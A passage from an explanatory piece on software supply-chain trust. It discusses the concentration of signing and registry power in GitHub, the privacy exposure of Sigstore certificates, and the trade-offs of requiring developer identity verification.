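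Trust remains concentrated in GitHub. Nearly all the signing identities in Santos-Grueiro's samples came from GitHub Actions, and GitHub also runs npm. A serious break-in at GitHub could therefore affect the source code, the build, the signed record and the registry at once. Independent rebuilding would reduce this risk if more packages could pass it.

Some developers also have good reasons not to reveal who they are. A Sigstore certificate can contain a person's email address, and the public log keeps it. Signing through a build service avoids much of this exposure because the certificate then names a repository, which can belong to a pseudonymous account. Researchers have also proposed more private designs, such as Speranza in 2023. Requiring identity documents would make throwaway accounts harder to create, but it would also drive away some honest volunteers, and it wouldn't stop an attacker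 who steals a verified developer's account.
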